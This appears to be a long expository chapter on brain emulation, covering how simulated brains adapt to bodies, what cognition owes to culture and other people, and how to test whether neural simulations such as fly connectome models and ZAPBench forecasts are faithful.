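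Animals cannot learn to compensate for some changes. In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. The frogs struck downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct their aim. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted a hoverfly's head upside down, which swapped left and right in its view, and the fly went round in circles. To see why, suppose a fly corrects a heading error *e* by turning against it, so that *e*′ = −2*e* and the error halves about every third of a second. Swapping left and right reverses the sign, giving *e*′ = 2*e*, and the error then doubles just as quickly, so a body with such a sign error is worse than one that is weak or slow.

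Adaptation also depends on particular parts of the brain. People with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, often fail to adjust their aim when prisms shift their view to one side. Similarly, Daniil Markov and colleagues (2021) found that larval zebrafish could react at once to an unexpected change in visual feedback but needed the cerebellum to adapt to a lasting one.

This evidence supports using a rough body only if the simulated brain can learn. Synapses never change in Shiu and colleagues' fly brain or in most of the large simulations described earlier, so these brains can't learn. When such a brain gets an unfamiliar body, researchers have to make all the adjustments themselves, in the link between the two. A human emulation with fixed synapses would have the same trouble adapting as a patient whose cerebellum no longer works, and probably more, so it would need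 a more accurate body than an emulation that can learn.

The bodies described here also include little beyond a skeleton and skin. They have legs, joints and eyes, but no gut that empties, no blood sugar and no hormones, so they can't make a brain hungry or tired. This makes no difference to a fly that only has to walk for a few seconds. But if a person lived in a simulation for years, an accurate stomach might matter more than an accurate knee, because hunger and fatigue affect almost everything a person decides. Nobody has tested how far a brain can adapt to losing all these signals at once.

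Learning to use a new body also changes the brain. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba and colleagues gave volunteers an extra robotic thumb, which they controlled with their toes. After five days the volunteers could use it for everyday tasks, and brain scans showed slight changes in how their brains represented their own fingers. An emulation that spends a month learning to use a virtual body will end up slightly different from the brain that the engineers scanned, as a person's brain changes when they learn to play the violin.

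## Supplying language, culture and other people

A simulated person with an accurate body and realistic physical surroundings would still have nobody to talk to. How much that matters depends on what human thinking gets from other people. Several psychologists think that children get their methods of thinking from society, as well as facts and company. If so, part of the algorithm that an engineer wants to copy began outside the brain. If society supplies only facts and company, the engineer can add it last.

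### Thinking learned from other people

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that children first do difficult things with someone else and only later alone, and that inner speech develops from conversation. For example, a father helping with a jigsaw says "find the edges first". Some months later the child says it aloud while working alone, and eventually only thinks it.

Talking to themselves seems to help young children work out what to do. Vygotsky found that this talk almost doubled when he made tasks harder, for instance by arranging for a pencil to be missing just as a child began to draw. He was testing the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's view that such speech was immature and served little purpose. When Vygotsky put the children among deaf children or speakers of a foreign language, the talk nearly disappeared, so they had apparently not yet separated talking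 to themselves from talking to others.

Michael Tomasello, an American psychologist, thinks people evolved a special readiness for this kind of learning. Towards the end of their first year, babies begin to share attention with adults, looking at a toy and checking that the adult is looking too. Sharing goals and attention lets people learn skills accurately enough to improve on them, so culture accumulates from one generation to the next. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got 74% right and the apes about half that. The apes had to learn from another species, which probably lowered their scores.

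Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, gives culture a larger role. She argues that culture passes on mechanisms of thought as well as beliefs. Her model case is reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading, yet readers have specialised brain mechanisms that work very well. Heyes thinks that language, imitation and mindreading (working out what other people think) are also "cognitive gadgets" that children build through social interaction. In her view, children's genetic starting point is much like a chimpanzee's, but with more friendliness, more interest in faces and voices, and a greater general capacity to learn.

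The best-known evidence that babies are born able to imitate has weakened. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that they were no more likely to stick out their tongues at an adult who did so than at one who did something else. But extending the argument from reading to language is a large step, because children need lessons to read but learn to speak without any. Critics also accuse Heyes of choosing her evidence selectively, particularly from twin studies, and point out that brain scans showing that literacy changes a region don't show that culture built the mechanism there. Brown's *Is cultural evolution always fast?* challenges the idea that cognitive gadgets could evolve quickly and adaptively.

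### Children in Romanian institutions

It would be unethical to deprive children of company as an experiment, but in 2001 researchers in Bucharest began studying the effect of giving institutionalized children more of it. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) reports that they chose 136 abandoned children, about 20 months old on average, from six institutions and randomly assigned half to foster families and half to usual care. Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the researchers set up and paid for a network of 56 families. They kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study, and all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to a family by the age of 18.

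*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues) reports tests of 95 of the participants at age 18. Those assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 73.5, compared with 64.7 for those assigned to care as usual. Young people from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged 94.8, so early foster care closed about 30% of the gap. The gain was clearest in verbal comprehension, at 11 points. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the foster group also coped better with everyday life.

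The quality of early caregiving statistically explained about half of the gain in IQ. Height, weight, head size and the children's hormonal response to stress did not explain it, which makes it less likely that foster care worked simply by improving the children's health. Humphreys and colleagues can't rule out better food or schools. The comparison with children from the community is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody assigned children to institutions at random and the two groups may have differed before birth.

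So an infant's brain seems to need people who respond to it, as well as food, shelter and things to look at. This is evidence that society helps the brain's abilities develop, but it doesn't show which abilities, if any, children adopt from the people around them.

### What reading does to a brain

For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned at school as children. Including the late learners allowed the team to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

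The visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left side of the brain, responded more strongly to letters in better readers. Reading skill accounted for 46.5% of the variation in this response. Reading also strengthened responses in early visual areas and changed how the brain processed speech. Most of these changes appeared even in people who had learned to read as adults, although some of these people used a wider network on both sides of the brain to read.

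Dehaene and colleagues expected reading to take over parts of the brain previously used for other things, and they found a small effect of this kind. The word area responded less to faces in people who could read than in illiterate people of similar social background. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with five-year-olds, reported in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*. The children had 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language.

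The two courses changed the children's visual responses differently, which is good evidence that teaching alters this part of the brain. The details fit the theory less well. The difference came mainly from a weaker response to words in the children who had studied spoken language, and children whose response to words grew did not lose any of their response to faces or cars. Two weeks may have been too short. In *The reading brain*, Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) say the nature of this retuning has long been debated.

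No human brain is culturally neutral, so simulations have no neutral standard to copy. A model based on a literate adult, for example, includes a mechanism that most people who have ever lived did not have.

### Signers without a sign for left

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua rarely met one another. A school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The children combined the gestures they had used at home into a new sign language. Pupils who arrived in the 1980s learned it from them and made it richer, for example by showing left and right more consistently.

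Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, tested both generations as adults. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* describes the procedure. An experimenter hid a token in a corner of a small room with one red wall, then blindfolded the signer and turned them round until they were disoriented. The signer then had to say where the token was. Another test used a tabletop model of a room, which the experimenter rotated while the signer couldn't see.

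The younger signers, then in their twenties, did better on both tests than the older ones, who were in their thirties and had been signing for longer. The younger signers did as well as American undergraduates, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010). Young children who fail this task usually choose the corner diagonally opposite, which looks the same if one notices only which walls are long. The older signers' mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong corners, so they seem to have used neither the red wall's colour nor the room's shape.

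People born ten years apart may differ in many ways besides vocabulary, but a general advantage for the younger group would not predict that success on each task would go with a different feature of the language. Signers who marked left and right consistently did better after being turned round, while those who had consistent signs for the object used as a reference point did better with the rotated model. Experiments with hearing children also suggest that words can cause the improvement. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* describes one by Jeffrey Loewenstein and Dedre Gentner, in which children had to find a card in the same position in a second box. Children who had just heard the experimenter use words such as "on" did better than those who had heard only "right here".

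In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf adults who had never joined the signing community and communicated with their hearing families through gestures of their own. They knew what a person across the table could see, but they failed tests of false belief, which require understanding that someone who missed a change will act on outdated information. Eight hearing adults with almost no schooling did better, as did six of the older signers, though not everyone in those groups passed. Four people is a very small sample, but at least 26 years of watching others get things wrong had not been enough for them to pass. If this result holds more widely, surrounding a simulated child with people who only move about and smile would not teach the child to understand them.

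### A crew that finds a ship's position

The children Vygotsky described eventually learn to do alone what they once did with help, but some procedures remain divided among several people. The anthropologist Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a single computing system. Near harbour, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, observers sight landmarks through a telescope and report each direction as a three-digit number of degrees. A plotter uses each number to draw a line through the landmark on the chart, and the ship's position is where the lines cross.

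Two lines are enough to give a position, but the crew always uses three so that a mistake will show. Suppose a lighthouse lies due north of the ship (000), a water tower due east (090) and a church two nautical miles to the north-east (045). If the observer swaps two digits and reports the church at 054, its line will miss the ship's true position by 2 × sin 9°, or 0.31 nautical miles. The three lines then form a large triangle instead of almost meeting at a point, which tells the plotter that something is wrong. With only the church and the lighthouse, the two lines would still have crossed at a point, and nothing in the crossing would have shown that the position was wrong.

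The observer doesn't need to know anything about the chart, and the plotter never looks at the church. Seifert and Hutchins found that individual crew members made surprisingly many errors but the team caught almost all of them. Sailors take bearings before they move on to plotting, so a plotter can often tell how a bad number arose. The team's accuracy therefore depends on how it is organised, and examining one member's brain wouldn't reveal how accurate the team is. Hutchins also simulated groups of neural networks that exchanged information, and found that more communication could make a group perform worse, because the networks could converge on an answer before they had processed enough evidence.

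Hutchins applies Marr's three levels to the whole system. Western and Micronesian navigators compute the same thing by different procedures. A Micronesian navigator traditionally uses no chart and imagines the canoe standing still while islands slide past beneath the stars.

This shows that a copy of the plotter's brain would reproduce only part of the process that keeps the ship from running aground. It doesn't show that a crew has a mind of its own, or that the procedure is too much for one person, since on the open sea one sailor does the whole job alone with the same instruments. Simulating the rest of the process would take more than a flowchart of who reports to whom. Hutchins points out that his computing elements are people, and that rank and military identity affect how they talk to one another.

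### Copying an adult or raising an infant

An engineer who copied an adult's brain accurately would get the results of an upbringing without providing one. The synapses presumably already hold the reader's word area, the signer's grasp of left and right and the father's advice about jigsaws. Heyes warns that people can't pass a cognitive mechanism from one head to another, because each child has to build it over many interactions. A whole-brain copy avoids this problem by reproducing the finished mechanism and everything it connects to.

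*What's the opposite of substrate independence?* (2021), a blog post, objects that a human mind is "constructed from the inside", while an outsider can specify a program completely and build it. This is a serious problem for writing a mind by hand, but less of one for copying a mind, because the original person has already constructed it.

In 1950 Turing suggested the alternative of programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. If Heyes is right, a child's brain has less built in than most psychologists suppose, though it still has a powerful ability to learn and an interest in faces. If her critics are right, the engineer must also work out what genes contribute to language and mindreading. Either way, the model needs rules for how a brain grows, since an infant's brain adds and removes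 connections on a huge scale. A copy of an adult brain could manage with much less of this rewiring.

Someone then has to bring the child up. The Bucharest results suggest that meeting its physical needs would not be enough, and that mistakes in the first two years could still affect it at 18. Human-scale simulations have also so far run far too slowly for living teachers to raise it.

Language models acquire a great deal of culture from text, without a body or a childhood. By late 2026 they can write fluently in many languages, carry out long programming jobs and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Even GPT-4, an older model, solved 75% of the false-belief problems that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave it, about as many as a six-year-old would. Gagne and Coppola's participants, who had years of human company but no shared language, failed such problems. Text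 evidently carries much of what people learn from one another. But the success of language models doesn't show that a simulated infant could grow up on reading alone. People with bodies and families wrote the text, the models train on trillions of words while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, and the models aren't simulations of brains.

### Keeping a copy company

An adult copy would not need raising, but it would still need other people. Adults' brains change when their surroundings become monotonous and they see fewer people. Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported in 2019 that part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had shrunk by about 7% in nine people who spent 14 months at an Antarctic research station. The study can't separate the effect of isolation from that of monotonous surroundings, but a copy in a small virtual house would have both problems.

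Adults also divide mental work with people they know. In 1991 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked couples and pairs of strangers to memorise material together. The couples remembered more than the strangers when the pairs could divide the task themselves, apparently because each partner knew what the other would remember. When the experimenters assigned who should remember what, the couples did worse than the strangers. Someone copied without their partner might therefore seem more forgetful than the original, even if the copy of the brain were perfect.

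If the companions are full brain simulations, they need companions too. A simulated community would meet that need, because its members could keep each other company. With the five-compartment model from earlier, a village of 150 people would need up to 51,000 petaFLOP/s and 390 petabytes of memory, which is the memory of about 72 El Capitans. The villagers would also go without everything they used to get from outsiders, such as new books and medical advice.

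Raising infants makes the regress harder, because the first simulated children need adults, who must have been raised themselves. The Nicaraguan pupils show that children can create a language without learning one from adults. But they had families and gestures to start from, and the founding generation never fully acquired the spatial language that younger pupils developed. Simulated children without adults might eventually develop a culture, but it would be different from ours.

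Engineers can avoid the regress by letting living people talk to the simulation, which then has to run in real time, or by using simpler programs as companions. Some followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein would object to the programs. They hold that words have meaning only within a shared way of life, in which other people can correct someone who uses a word wrongly, and some of them think those people must be flesh and blood. Wolfendale replies that they give little reason for this last requirement beyond the fact that we happen to live that way. His reply seems right, but not every program would be a good companion, since a companion, human or software, that agreed with everything the copy said would never correct it.

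### The same brain with different thoughts

Society may also help to determine what a person's thoughts are about. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid with the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knows water's chemical composition, and has a double on Twin Earth who is identical to him if we ignore the water in their brains. When Oscar says "water is wet", he is talking about H₂O, while his double is talking about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't fix what the speaker's words mean, a view called externalism.

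Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts and to society in 1979. A man who has had arthritis in his wrists for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same internal history, in a community that differs only in that doctors also use "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. There, the man's belief is not about arthritis, and it may well be true.

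Twin Otto went to a different street from Otto because their notebooks differed, but Putnam's two Oscars behave identically, each looking for a colourless liquid when thirsty. Some philosophers therefore distinguish wide content, which depends on surroundings, from narrow content, which the two Oscars share, and say that psychology needs only the narrow kind. So, as with the notebook, externalism matters less for predicting what a copy does than for claims about what it believes.

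If externalism is right, someone who has spent their whole life in a simulation may not be thinking about tomatoes when they say "tomato". Chalmers argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022) that nearly all their beliefs are still true. Their word "tomato" refers to the virtual objects that have always caused them to use it, and those objects really are red, round and on the table, in the inhabitant's sense of those words. On his view, the inhabitant is mistaken only about what underlies the physics they know, which is computation.

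Chalmers's argument works best for a simulation as detailed as the real world. Engineers will probably save computing power by simulating tomatoes roughly, without cells. Someone who grew up in such a simulation would be right that a tomato is red, but wrong if they came to believe from a virtual biology book that it was made of cells.

An adult copy differs because its words already have a history. When it remembers the tomatoes its original grew, a causal chain leads back through the scan to real plants, so the memory is plausibly about them. But if it wakes in a virtual kitchen that it takes to be real and thinks "there's a tomato", the thought is probably false, because it still uses "tomato" to mean a real fruit. The copy can correct the mistake if someone tells it where it is. Otherwise, its word may gradually come to refer to virtual tomatoes, as a word can change its meaning for someone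 who moves abroad. Burge's argument implies that the meaning of "arthritis" could also shift if the copy's new companions used the word for any sort of ache.

Even an exact copy of a brain doesn't fully determine what the copy thinks. Suppose engineers run two copies of one scan, connecting one to a robot in a real kitchen and the other to a perfect virtual replica. For a minute, the two might go through exactly the same states, so that a researcher who compared only their neurons would find no difference, even though one was thinking about a tomato and the other was mistaking a piece of software for one.

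## Testing whether the simulation is faithful

Many different controllers can make a simulated animal move like a real one, so lifelike movement alone doesn't show that the simulation is faithful. If engineers trained part of the system to imitate real animals, lifelike movement may show only that the training worked.

### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues demonstrated this with the worm-driven fly mentioned earlier, which they call a digital sphinx. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with fixed connections taken from its connectome. Artificial networks translated the fly body's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Deep reinforcement learning then adjusted these artificial networks until the sphinx reproduced the leg movements of real walking flies, even though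 worms have no legs.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a brain supplies two rhythms, sin *t* and cos *t*. A trained link can combine them to give each leg the same rhythm shifted by any amount φ, because

sin(*t* + φ) = cos φ sin *t* + sin φ cos *t*

Walking flies often move three legs together and then the other three. The link can produce this gait by setting φ to 0 for three legs and to π, half a cycle, for the rest. It could do so whether the two rhythms came from a fly, a worm or a pair of pendulums. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness for a trained network to map their activity onto plausible leg movements.

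Three reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but had reservations about the experiment. Brunton and Tuthill's team wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, since all the learning happened outside the worm's connectome. But they didn't test a random network, or one with the worm's connections shuffled, and a reviewer asked for both. Two reviewers also noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the artificial network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. In that case the worm's wiring did contribute something, and the method might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

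One reviewer also wondered how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. They couldn't have told from the walking, because a fly with the right brain would walk too.

### Flies that play Doom

In September 2026, within days of the announcement of the male fly's connectome, programmers were connecting simulations of it to computer games. One video showed a simulated fly playing Beat Saber, in which players slash at blocks in time to music. According to Mineault, its maker said the system was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault adds that the system made little use of visual input. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths to suit the task, and their results have the same weakness as the sphinx.

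Alex Wormuth's Doom-playing fly learned in a more biological way. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 visual neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour. When the character gets hurt, the program activates two dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, where real flies learn associations.

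So far the fly plays badly. Infobae reports that the character still wasn't surviving after thousands of rounds, and PlayGround.ru reports that an earlier version failed simple conditioning tests. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Wormuth says the fly has killed an enemy but probably hasn't learned that it needs to. Jessica Paquette's fly did no better at Super Mario 64. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, her video shows Mario repeatedly taking off and bumping into a wall.

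These failures aren't good evidence against the brain model either. Flies have no neuron for firing a shotgun, so Wormuth had to choose which neural activity would fire it, and a living fly connected to the game in the same way might play just as badly. A game can test fidelity only if we know how well a real fly would play through the same interface. The failed conditioning tests are more informative, because real flies learn by conditioning.

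### Different circuits, same activity

Comparing the simulation's neural activity with the animal's is a more demanding test, but very different circuits can also produce the same activity, which is called parameter degeneracy. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) showed this for a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. They simulated more than 20 million versions of it, with different synapse strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters, even though their synapse strengths varied widely.

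Because of degeneracy, a modeller may not need the exact strength of every synapse. Real animals with similar behaviour also differ in these details. But two circuits that behave the same under normal conditions can behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a neuron's firing rate equals its excitation minus its inhibition. In one circuit these are 50 and 30 spikes a second, and in another 25 and 5, so both neurons fire 20 times a second. If a drug blocks the inhibition, the first neuron fires 50 times a second and the second 25.

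Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) found a related problem when they applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip whose workings are fully known, the 6502 processor used in early home computers. They simulated the chip running three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing some transistors stopped one game but not the others. Each of those transistors does only a small part of some general operation, such as addition, which that game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors' activity also tracked the screen's brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.

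This result is a bigger problem for understanding a brain than for copying one. Enthusiasts had built the simulated chip from microscope photographs of its wiring, and it ran the games because engineers already knew how each transistor behaves. The list of which transistor removals stop which games is also an excellent test of any other model of the chip, even if it doesn't explain how the chip works, because a faithful model should fail to run the same games when the same transistors are removed.

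### Predicting a zebrafish's brain

The usual first test of a model's simulated neural activity is to hide part of a recording and have the model predict it. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of this kind, based on a recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The fish saw nine kinds of visual scene over two hours while a microscope measured a fluorescent signal that brightens when neurons are active. The microscope scanned the whole brain about every 0.9 seconds, too slowly to show individual spikes.

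A program receives either 4 or 256 scans and must predict the next 32, which cover about half a minute of activity. For eight of the scenes, the team used 70% of the recording for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for the final test. They kept the ninth scene entirely for testing. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and measured activity, so lower is better.

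The best of the original models was a U-Net, a network that predicts the three-dimensional video of the brain directly. *Aster* (2026) reports that the U-Net's error was 0.0182 when predicting one scan ahead from four scans. Aster, an AI system that writes and improves research software, produced a program with the same error using 190 times less computing. The lowest error listed in the paper is 0.0176, for a program written by Google's AI tree search. But Google's own account, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), says the search beat the U-Net except at one scan ahead, so it is uncertain which is more accurate at that distance. When the search used a biophysical model of neurons, the result only matched ordinary forecasting methods.

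*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but we can't compare that error with these scores because the model predicts estimated spike probabilities in different recordings. The paper also reports a test on a fish left out of training, which isn't possible with ZAPBench because it includes only one fish.

We can't judge how close a model is to perfect from an error of 0.0182 alone, so it helps to compare the model with simple baselines. One baseline repeats the average response to each scene. When predicting 32 scans ahead from four scans of input, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it.

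An unfaithful model can have a lower mean absolute error than a perfect simulation. Suppose a neuron is active at random in 30% of scans, and we score activity as 1 and silence as 0. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.3. A perfect simulation would also be active at random in 30% of scans, but usually not the same ones, so its average error would be 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

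Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures that compare distributions, such as the continuous ranked probability score. To calculate it, we run the simulation many times, take its average error, and subtract half the average difference between runs. The perfect simulation then scores 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21, while the dead neuron still scores 0.3.

### Allowing for noise

Even a perfect model can't predict a recording perfectly, because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same input. Suppose a recording is a repeatable response plus noise that is independent on each trial. Its reliability *r* is the correlation between two repeats. If a model's prediction has a correlation of ρ with the repeatable response, its correlation with a single recording is ρ√*r*, so dividing by √*r* corrects for the noise.

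If a model correlates 0.6 with recordings whose reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is ρ = 0.6/√0.8, or about 0.67. The highest correlation any model could reach with one of these recordings is √0.8, or about 0.89. Averaging four repeats raises the reliability to about 0.94 and the model's measured correlation to about 0.65, but the corrected correlation stays at 0.67.

This calculation assumes the simulation has no noise of its own. If the simulation is also noisy, and two of its runs correlate at 0.8, we divide by √(0.8 × 0.8) instead and get 0.75.

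The correction is unsafe for very unreliable recordings. With a measured correlation of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1, the corrected value is 0.63. A reliability of 0.05 would give 0.89, so a small error in estimating reliability can make a mediocre model look excellent. The correction also treats every difference between repeats as noise. But an animal may respond differently the second time because it is tired or has learned something, and a faithful simulation should reproduce those changes.

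Nobody knows how accurately a model could predict the fish's brain activity in ZAPBench. Lueckmann and colleagues list several reasons why the activity is hard to predict, including the random release of transmitters at synapses, neuromodulators that the microscope can't detect, and smells or sounds that the experimenters didn't control.

The natural standard for a simulation is how much real animals vary. A simulation of a particular fly should differ from that fly no more than the fly differs from itself between occasions. A simulation of a typical fly can differ from real flies as much as they differ from one another. Suppose one fly's responses on two occasions correlate at 0.8, while the responses of two different flies correlate at 0.5. A model whose responses correlate at 0.6 with the first fly's predicts them better than another fly's responses would, but less well than the first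 fly's own earlier responses. We might accept the model as a simulation of a typical fly, but not of that particular fly. A simulation of a particular person has to meet the stricter standard, because the differences between people are part of what it is meant to preserve.

Because of chaos, moment-by-moment comparisons work only over short periods. Over longer ones, researchers should compare how often each pattern of activity or behaviour occurs. Prinz, Bucher and Marder accepted a simulated circuit if its activity fell within the range of variation between lobsters, and hundreds of thousands of different circuits passed. A simulation's response when researchers interfere with the circuit therefore has to fall within the variation between animals too.

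### Interventions, new situations and learning

Researchers can silence or stimulate the same neurons in the animal and the simulation, then compare the effects. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend far more of these experiments because recordings of undisturbed activity often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters. The modeller should predict the effects before seeing the results. The tests should also include neurons that are expected to have no effect, because otherwise a model in which every neuron affects everything could score well.

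A model should also work in conditions that weren't in the data used to build it. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested whether a model that predicts well also has the right mechanism. The researchers used simZFish, the simulated zebrafish described earlier, because they knew every connection in its circuit. An AI system wrote hundreds of programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units, using recordings made while the simulated fish saw three patterns of visual motion. The researchers kept a fourth pattern for testing.

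The best program predicted new stretches of the three familiar patterns almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. It relied on connections within a group of cells that are not connected to each other in the simulated fish. The researchers then gave the AI system a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this second search did much better on the fourth pattern and correctly identified which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Its error in estimating the circuit's effective connections was more than 30 times smaller than the first program's.

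This is strong evidence that a model can score well on familiar conditions with the wrong mechanism, and that a connectome helps even without synapse strengths. Real recordings will be harder to work with, because simZFish has a simple circuit and the researchers could observe all its relevant activity. They also found that without its sensory input, the correct circuit model made worse predictions than a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its recent average. So before rejecting a brain model, researchers have to check that they gave it the right input.

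Tests of learning have to follow the simulation for longer. The ZAPBench recording begins with a test like Ahrens and colleagues', in which the fish had to adjust its swimming effort. A simulation that started from the fish's earlier state should adjust about as quickly as the fish did. Researchers could also pair a smell with a shock, then test an hour and a day later whether a simulated fly avoids the smell as often as real flies do. A model with fixed synapses might pass a test lasting seconds, if lingering activity can store the information, but it would probably fail the test a day later.

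### Comparing with the wrong wiring

The controls missing from the sphinx experiment are useful in all these tests. If a model with the wrong wiring scores as well as one with the real wiring, the score is no evidence that the wiring matters. Both models need the same training, and the wrong wiring should resemble the real wiring in simple respects. A common method is to keep each neuron's number of inputs and outputs but change which neurons they connect to.

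Jin, Zhu and colleagues included this control when they trained a fly connectome to move a simulated fly's body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, 2026). Cho, Kang and Kim used the same control for tasks that no fly performs (*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, 2026). They ignored the original synapse strengths in the male fly's connectome and trained a new strength for each of its 25.6 million connections. Their rewired versions kept less than 0.6% of the original connections.

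On sums with answers up to 100, the real wiring got 92.8% of unfamiliar problems right, and the rewired networks got 67.9%. In a second task, the network received two touches on its legs and had to match each order of touches to the right description. The real wiring scored 61.6% and the rewired networks 44.2%, where guessing would score 16.7%. In another comparison, with 20 rewired networks, the real wiring scored 71.4% and the best rewired network 58.9%.

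These results suggest that the fly's wiring has a useful structure beyond the number of connections per neuron. They don't show that the model simulates a fly faithfully, because real flies don't do arithmetic. The advantage may also come simply from two-way connections. About 30% of connections in the real network run between neurons that also connect in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the rewired ones. A control that kept these two-way connections could test this. Cho and colleagues also cite a study of the fly's visual system by Dhiman (2026), in which most of the apparent advantage of the real wiring disappeared once the controls were fair.

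The best way to test a simulation's fidelity is to compare it with the real animal on something the animal does, such as responding to sugar, which Shiu and colleagues tested in their shuffled fly brains.

### Criteria for a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues think the field lacks standard tests and that such tests should include embodied behaviour and responses to interventions. They also set out minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, based on seven scales. The table gives the two ends of each scale and shows roughly where Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model falls.

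| Scale | Least like a brain | Most like a brain | Shiu and colleagues' fly brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial or random | Complete, with verified synapses | Proofread connectome |
| Coverage | Small circuit | About the whole body | Brain without nerve cord |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, perhaps including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections change, grow and disappear | None |
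| Neuron model | Simple artificial units | Compartments | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for spikes |

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them. The simulated fly brain does well on wiring and coverage but is at the bottom of the scales for plasticity and neuromodulation. BAAIWorm's neurons have compartments, but it includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% for a "whole brain". The human-scale simulation on LineShine has enough neurons, but its wiring is random and its synapses never change.

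These criteria describe what goes into a model, so they can't replace tests of what it does. They also partly presuppose how much detail a simulation needs. If a model without neuromodulators passed every test of a fly's behaviour over a day, including interventions and new situations, it would be odd to reject it for leaving them out. But no model has yet passed anything like that range of tests, and what a model leaves out is a good clue to where it will fail.

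### Which tests need a closed loop

Some of these tests can use recorded or fixed input, while others need a body and a world that respond to the simulated brain:

| Test | Fixed input is enough | Closed loop needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity | Response to a brief flash or sound | Long forecasts while the animal controls what it sees |
| Silencing or stimulating neurons | Immediate effect on other neurons | Effect on behaviour after the movement changes what the animal senses |
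| New situations | An unfamiliar pattern in front of a still animal | A push, rough ground or an altered body |
| Learning | A smell and a shock on a fixed schedule | Learning from the results of the animal's own actions |

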